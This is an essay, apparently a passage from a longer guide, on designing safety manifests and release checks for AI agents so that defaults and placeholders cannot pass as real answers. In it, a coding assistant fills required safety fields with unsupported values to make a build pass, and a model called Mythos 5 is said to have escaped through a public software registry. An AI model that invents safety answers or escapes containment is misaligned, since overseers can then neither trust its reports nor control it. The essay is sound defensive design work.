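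Version 3 of Protocol Buffers stopped recording whether anyone had set a basic value, such as a number or a yes/no answer. Developers who needed to know had to wrap each value in its own small message. *How To Implement Field Presence for Proto3* reports that people inside and outside Google found the wrappers inefficient and awkward, so release 3.12 experimentally restored the old behaviour for any field labelled `optional`. Since release 3.15, the label has worked without a special switch. The Protocol Buffers documentation now recommends it for every basic field, and the newest versions of the format record whether a field was set unless a developer turns that off.

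The return of `optional` fields is a good example of failing loudly. Many teams had written their own code generators, and an old generator might have produced code that mishandled the new fields. The compiler therefore refuses to process a file with `optional` fields until the generator declares that it supports them, and the user gets an error message saying to ask the generator's owner for an update. The declaration is one line of code, and the instructions warn developers not to release it before they have added and tested the support. A developer who pastes in the sample line too early is claiming support that nobody has checked.

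The format still doesn't record whether a list is present, but it does record whether a message is, so a designer can put the list inside a message. For the billing agent, it is simpler to add a field that records whether anybody searched for limitations.

### Require an answer and supply none

Even with the better type, the engineer can release the agent without answering the question. The *schema*, the file of rules that a validator applies to every manifest, should therefore require the field and give it no default.

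```
file     (no network_access line)
rule     network_access must be true, false or unknown; no default
message  network_access is missing. Write true, false or unknown.
```

The words "no default" are there because tools handle defaults in a schema differently. In JSON Schema, a common language for such rules, a default is only an annotation, though some tools still use it to fill in missing values. JSON Schema's *Annotations* explains that validators don't use it this way, and that it typically tells people how to interpret a missing value.

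| Tool | What happens if a field with a default is missing |
|---|---|
| A validator that follows the JSON Schema documentation | The field stays missing |
| Ajv with `useDefaults` on | Ajv inserts the default, even if the field is required |
| Ajv with `useDefaults` set to `"empty"` | The same, and Ajv also replaces `null` and empty text |
| PHP JSON Schema Model Generator | The generated code supplies the default if the field is optional |

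In an example from *Modifying data during validation*, part of the documentation for the JavaScript validator Ajv, a record that lacks a required field passes because Ajv inserts the default before checking whether the field is there. Ajv also changes the record itself, so the next program finds a value that looks as if somebody typed it. The `"empty"` setting is worse for safety records because it also replaces `null`, which a careful author may have written to show that there was no answer yet. PHP JSON Schema Model Generator's *Default values* describes a milder design, which leaves an explicit `null` alone.

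A designer who doesn't know which tools will read the schema could add a default that breaks the schema's rules, such as `unanswered` for a field that takes only three other values. JSON Schema discourages invalid defaults but permits them. Lumenize, a toolkit that fills in defaults before it validates, then reports an error at that field. This is slightly ugly, and leaving the default out is better if the company controls the tools that read the schema.

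The rule for `evaluations_complete` needs a different fix because the old validator accepted only `true`. The new schema also accepts `false` and `unknown`, and the release check now determines what an agent with unfinished evaluations may do.

Many experienced engineers dislike required fields. Protocol Buffers removed them in version 3, and its *Proto Best Practices* advises developers never to add one, because in four years somebody may have to put an empty string or a zero in a field that no longer matters. The risk of such invented answers is a good reason to permit `unknown`. It is also a reason to put the requirement in the company's rules for new releases, where the company can drop it in an afternoon, rather than in the format that every program uses to read old files.

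If a field is required, there is no blank for a reader to misinterpret. But every tool that writes manifests has to change on the day the rule takes effect.

### Let the generator write something that fails

The schema can't help if the generator supplies a plausible answer to every question. npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, has both a bad and a good default for new projects. According to npm's documentation, `npm init` by default gives the project the ISC licence, which lets anyone reuse the code. Many developers presumably never decided that. Sample output in the newsletter One Tip a Week shows that the same command also writes a test script that only prints "Error: no test specified" and fails. A developer who runs the tests learns immediately that there aren't any, but may not notice the licence until much later.

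The billing agent's generator should treat its four fields the way npm treats tests.

```
file     network_access: ANSWER_ME
rule     ANSWER_ME is never a valid value
message  network_access: replace ANSWER_ME with true, false or unknown
```

This works better than leaving the line out, because the engineer can see the question while editing the file. It prevents default claims from being added when a tool creates a file, and it takes very little work to build. The drawback is that a new project no longer passes its first check.

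Django, a framework for building websites, avoids this by separating development from release. Each new Django project needs a secret key that protects security features, and Django generates one so that the developer can start work immediately. Gibson's *Adjust default SECRET_KEY to use `dj::insecure` prefix* proposed starting each generated key with a label that marks it as insecure, and adding a matching check for deployment. The check now warns anyone about to publish a site with such a key that Django generated it automatically. The billing agent could likewise run on the engineer's laptop with all four markers in place, as long as no customer can reach it.

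### Record where each value came from

Suppose the engineer now asks a coding assistant to get the build working. The assistant finds four errors and replaces each marker with a value the schema accepts. The file again contains `false`, `true`, an empty list and `safety-team`, and it satisfies every rule so far.

To catch this, the record has to show for each value who or what set it, when, and on what evidence.

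```
file     network_access: false
           set_by: coding assistant, for J. Marsh
           set_on: 2 March
           evidence: none
rule     a program's value needs a measurement behind it
message  network_access: a coding assistant wrote "false" without evidence
```

The tool that writes a value has to record that it did so, because the version history programmers already keep shows only who saved a change. If an engineer saves a folder of generated files, the history puts the engineer's name on every line.

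The software should fill in `set_by` from the signed-in person's account. People must not be able to type it, or somebody will paste in `safety-team`. The company's review system should fill in `approved_by`, and only after a named person has approved that exact version of the manifest. A team can't sign in, so the message for the old line would be "no approval on record from any person".

If the evidence entry also names the project, this step catches copied text. When Marsh copies a line from the invoicing agent, that agent's test log comes with it, and the validator can reject the log because it belongs to another project. Recording provenance would help ToolUniverse too. If its software stored the word "fallback" beside a last-resort hint, the next lookup wouldn't treat that hint as an author's choice.

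Provenance probably takes the most work to build of these measures, because every tool that touches the file has to support it. Filling in the evidence entry also takes time, so a company could reasonably ask for evidence only where a wrong answer would remove a safeguard. For example, `network_access: false` would need a test, but `true` would not need any evidence.

### Check the answers before release

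The release check brings the earlier rules together at the last moment when stopping is cheap. For the file that the coding assistant completed, with one marker left over, it might print this:

```
RELEASE BLOCKED: billing-agent
network_access        "false", written by a program, no evidence
evaluations_complete  still holds ANSWER_ME
known_limitations     empty list, no record of a search
approved_by           no approval on record from any person
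0 answered, 0 unknown, 4 unanswered
```

The old dashboard would have counted four filled fields out of four. The last line of the new message counts answers separately from fields that someone marked as unknown, so people can't raise the total just by filling in a box, as they can with the AIBOM score.

The check should reject any value that consists only of a known placeholder, such as "More Information Needed" or "No description available". It shouldn't search for placeholders inside longer text, because that would block a manifest whose author had good reason to mention "TODO". Somebody also needs to maintain the list of placeholders, because each new template brings its own. No list will catch "This agent may have limitations", but the software can detect that the same sentence appears in 300 manifests and send one of the authors a query about it. Someone who copies the sentence can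 still get past the check by changing a few words.

The people who write the check also have to test it on bad records. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the MCP specification with the two most downloaded kits for building MCP software. It found 13 rules that the Python kit didn't enforce and 19 that the TypeScript kit didn't. In one kind of gap, the specification requires a field but the kit fills in a default when the field is missing, so a program can't then tell an incomplete message from a complete one.

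Both kits had passed all 42 applicable checks in MCP's official test suite and everything a second suite required, but neither suite had found any of the gaps. Both suites mostly send messages that obey the rules, and a test program built on the same kit may block a bad message before it reaches the software under test.

Sun and colleagues then sent deliberately malformed values to 32 public servers, from companies that include Adobe, Google and Microsoft.

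| Where the malformed value was | Servers that could process it | Refused it | Looked it up and found nothing | Accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website address in the opening handshake | 32 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Icon address in the opening handshake | 32 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Identifier in a request for data | 21 | 15 | 5 | 1 |

A bad icon address does little harm, and all the servers used TypeScript, so the result of 32 out of 32 can't be generalized to all MCP software. As the bottom row shows, most of the servers checked a value they needed for the job, but none checked a value that only described something. Safety fields are mostly descriptions too, so it isn't safe to assume that a kit or a server checks them.

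For the billing agent, the remedy is a folder of broken manifests, at least one for each rule. One lacks a field, another holds a placeholder, and a third has an empty list with no record of a search. If the release check passes any of them, the build stops. Writing these files takes perhaps a day, and they would show if the validator had started filling in defaults after an update.

### A guardrail that failed too late

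An error message isn't much use if it comes after the system is in service. Drupal, a program for managing websites, has an AI module with *guardrails*, filters that check what visitors ask. One guardrail uses a language model to decide whether a question is on a forbidden topic. Site owners can install it from a ready-made package, which doesn't name a supplier for the language model so that the package works on any site.

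breidert, in *Guardrail plugin restrict_to_topic crashes with PHP warnings and PluginNotFoundException*, describes what happened next. An administrator who opened the guardrail's settings found the site's default provider already selected, along with some technical warnings. Nobody had saved that choice, and the guardrail had no provider. When a visitor then asked something like "What medication should I take?", the guardrail crashed with the message that the plugin "" does not exist. If the administrator had pressed "save" without changing anything, both faults would have gone away.

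The form's default was a false claim, because it showed a setting that the guardrail didn't have. The crash was easy to notice and presumably better than letting the question through unchecked. But it happened while a visitor was waiting, and the error message referred to an empty plugin when it should have referred to the missing setting.

breidert proposed that the guardrail should use the site's default provider if nobody has chosen one. If the site has no default either, the guardrail should stop the request and report "No AI provider configured for topic classification", with advice on where to set one. That would make the form accurate and the message useful. It would still leave a judgment that nobody has made, which is whether the site's default model is any good at recognising medical questions. A short test when the package is installed, with one question that the guardrail should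 stop and one that it should allow, would reveal a missing provider before any visitor arrived. It might reveal a hopeless model as well.

A stricter check of the settings file couldn't have singled out a missing provider. In *Fix*, khader reports that the module's schema didn't declare the guardrail's own settings, including the provider and the model, so strict validation failed on every guardrail, whether or not the provider was missing.

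(breidert's report starts with a form that nobody completed. It still reads "[One-line status update for stakeholders]" and gives the date as "MM/DD/YYYY". These are good placeholders, because no reader could take them for an update or a date.)

### Test what a program can test

A program can check some statements, so nobody has to vouch for them. Before each run, for example, a program on the billing agent's machine can try to reach the internet and compare the result with the manifest, as Anthropic now requires before its cybersecurity tests.

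```
file     network_access: false
rule     before each run, a test must confirm this value
message  RUN STOPPED: manifest says offline, test reached the internet
```

For this one field, the test catches a false value wherever it came from, including a lie or a mistake. It doesn't help with `known_limitations`, because a program can't test for problems nobody has thought of.

A careless test can also produce default claims. If the program tries one outside address and gets no reply, the machine may be sealed off or the address may be down. So the tester should try the same address at the same time from a second machine known to be online.

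| Agent's machine | Machine known to be online | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Connects | Either result | The agent is online |
| Doesn't connect | Connects | This route is closed |
| Doesn't connect | Doesn't connect | Unknown, so the run waits |

A test that crashes or that somebody skips also belongs in the bottom row. GitHub's rule that a skipped job counts as a success would be dangerous here.

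The middle row covers only the route the program tried. Mythos 5 got out through a public software registry, which a test of ordinary websites might have missed. The test therefore needs a list of routes, which somebody has to keep up to date. Running the test takes a few seconds and costs almost nothing, though a faulty test will sometimes stop a safe run.

### Let old answers lapse

An expiry date catches stale statements. It also catches some copying, because a pasted answer can bring an old date with it. When an answer expires, the software must change it to `unknown`, because resetting the field to its default value would record another claim nobody made.

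An answer should also lapse when the thing it describes changes. An expiry date alone would not have helped with the billing agent, which got web search on the first afternoon.

```
file     network_access: false
           answered_for: bill_lookup
rule     an answer lapses when the agent's list of tools changes
message  network_access: web_search is new, please answer again
```

How long should an answer last if nothing visible changes? Let *c* be the cost of renewing it and *T* the time between renewals, in years. Let λ be the number of times a year that the true answer changes without anyone noticing, and *h* the cost of relying on a wrong answer for a year. Renewals cost *c*/*T* a year. Each unnoticed change goes undetected for half an interval on average, which costs λ*hT*/2 a year. The total is lowest when

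*T* = √(2*c* / (λ*h*)),

provided that changes are rare compared with renewals.

Suppose the answer changes once a year and relying on a wrong one costs 100,000 dollars a year. If checking the network takes 10 dollars' worth of an engineer's time, the engineer should do it about every five days. An automatic test that costs one cent is worth running every four hours, which in practice means before each run. An evaluation that costs 5,000 dollars should be repeated about every four months. It costs 500 times as much as the engineer's check but should happen only about 22 times less often, because the best interval between checks grows with the square root of what each check costs.

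The drawback of expiry is that entries regularly need renewal, and people will click "still true" without looking if the form allows it. Renewal should require new evidence, or at least a look at the old evidence.

After all these repairs, the manifest might read as follows, in simplified notation:

```
network_access: true
  set_by: connection test, 5 March
  evidence: reached 2 of 3 outside addresses
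  lapses: at the next run
evaluations_complete: unknown
  reason: refund tests not started
  owner: payments team, accepted 3 March
  until_resolved: may not issue refunds
known_limitations: ["misreads bills in two currencies"]
  set_by: J. Marsh, 4 March
  evidence: 200 test questions, log 118
  lapses: 4 July, or when the tools or the model change
approved_by: D. Okafor
  recorded_by: review system, 5 March
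  covers: this version, without refunds
```

The new file has fifteen lines where the old one had four, and it makes the agent look worse. The head of security can now see that the agent is online, that it has a known fault and that nobody has tested its refunds.

### Blocked releases

Requiring too many fields can delay most releases. If engineers have a 95% chance of having each required answer ready on time, and the answers are independent, a manifest with four required fields has an 81% chance of being ready on time, and one with forty has a 13% chance. A company should therefore let an unfilled field stop the process only for the handful of fields where a wrong answer could do serious damage.

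If a field is marked `unknown` and has a named owner, the release should be allowed to go ahead in a restricted mode, as with the billing agent's refunds. Software has to enforce the restriction, for example by withholding the password for the refund system, because a line in a manifest can't stop a refund. Building this takes more work than writing the line, and it is hard to do when disabling one of the agent's abilities would also affect others.

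Blocking a release is sometimes more dangerous than allowing it. If the running version has a security hole, an unanswered question about the system's limitations shouldn't delay the fix. The check could allow a release with questions left unanswered from the previous version, as long as the release adds no new tools or permissions.

Staged warnings make the change easier. For the first two months, the check could print its message without blocking anything, while somebody counts the projects that would have failed. It could then block only new projects, and later put old ones into restricted mode on a date announced in every warning. PyTorch's experience suggests that some systems will still break.

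The staged start is also a chance to test whether these measures work. No published trial seems to have measured whether failing markers, provenance or expiry dates make safety records more accurate. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, recommend configuration checks, among other measures, after sorting 407 problem reports from MCP servers. They based their advice on faults that had occurred and a survey of practitioners, and didn't compare teams that use such checks with teams that don't. A large company could run that comparison by giving half of its new projects the old generator and half the new one, then checking after three months how many `network_access` lines were true in each group.

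### Habitual overrides

Every check that blocks releases eventually gets an override, and people under pressure use it. The testers who approved dangerous commands after fifty prompts would probably approve a blocked manifest too. An override should therefore let the release go ahead without changing the record.

```
file      known_limitations: unknown
override  R. Lindqvist, until 12 March, fixes a billing error
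effect    release allowed in restricted mode; field stays unknown
```

If the override wrote an empty list to satisfy the validator, the record would again contain an answer nobody gave. The person who grants the override should have to give a name and an end date, and somebody should count how often each rule is overridden. If people override a rule in nine releases out of ten, either the rule requires something that doesn't matter or the teams can't find the answer, and either way the rule needs changing.

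### What to do with old records

The company also has hundreds of manifests from before the repair, which may mix real answers with defaults. Converting every value in them to `unknown` would discard the real answers. Importing the values unchanged would give the defaults a new date and make them look newly checked. The safest course is to keep each old value and label it "imported, source unknown", which the release check treats as unanswered.

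Suppose there are 300 such projects. Checking all of their network connections at 10 dollars per project would cost 3,000 dollars, and the company can do that in the first week. Repeating all of their evaluations at 5,000 dollars per project would cost 1.5 million dollars. The evaluation fields therefore have to wait, each with an owner, and the agents that can spend money or delete data should come first. Some projects will turn out to have no owner. If nobody in the company will take responsibility for an agent, that is a good reason to switch it off after checking what depends on it.
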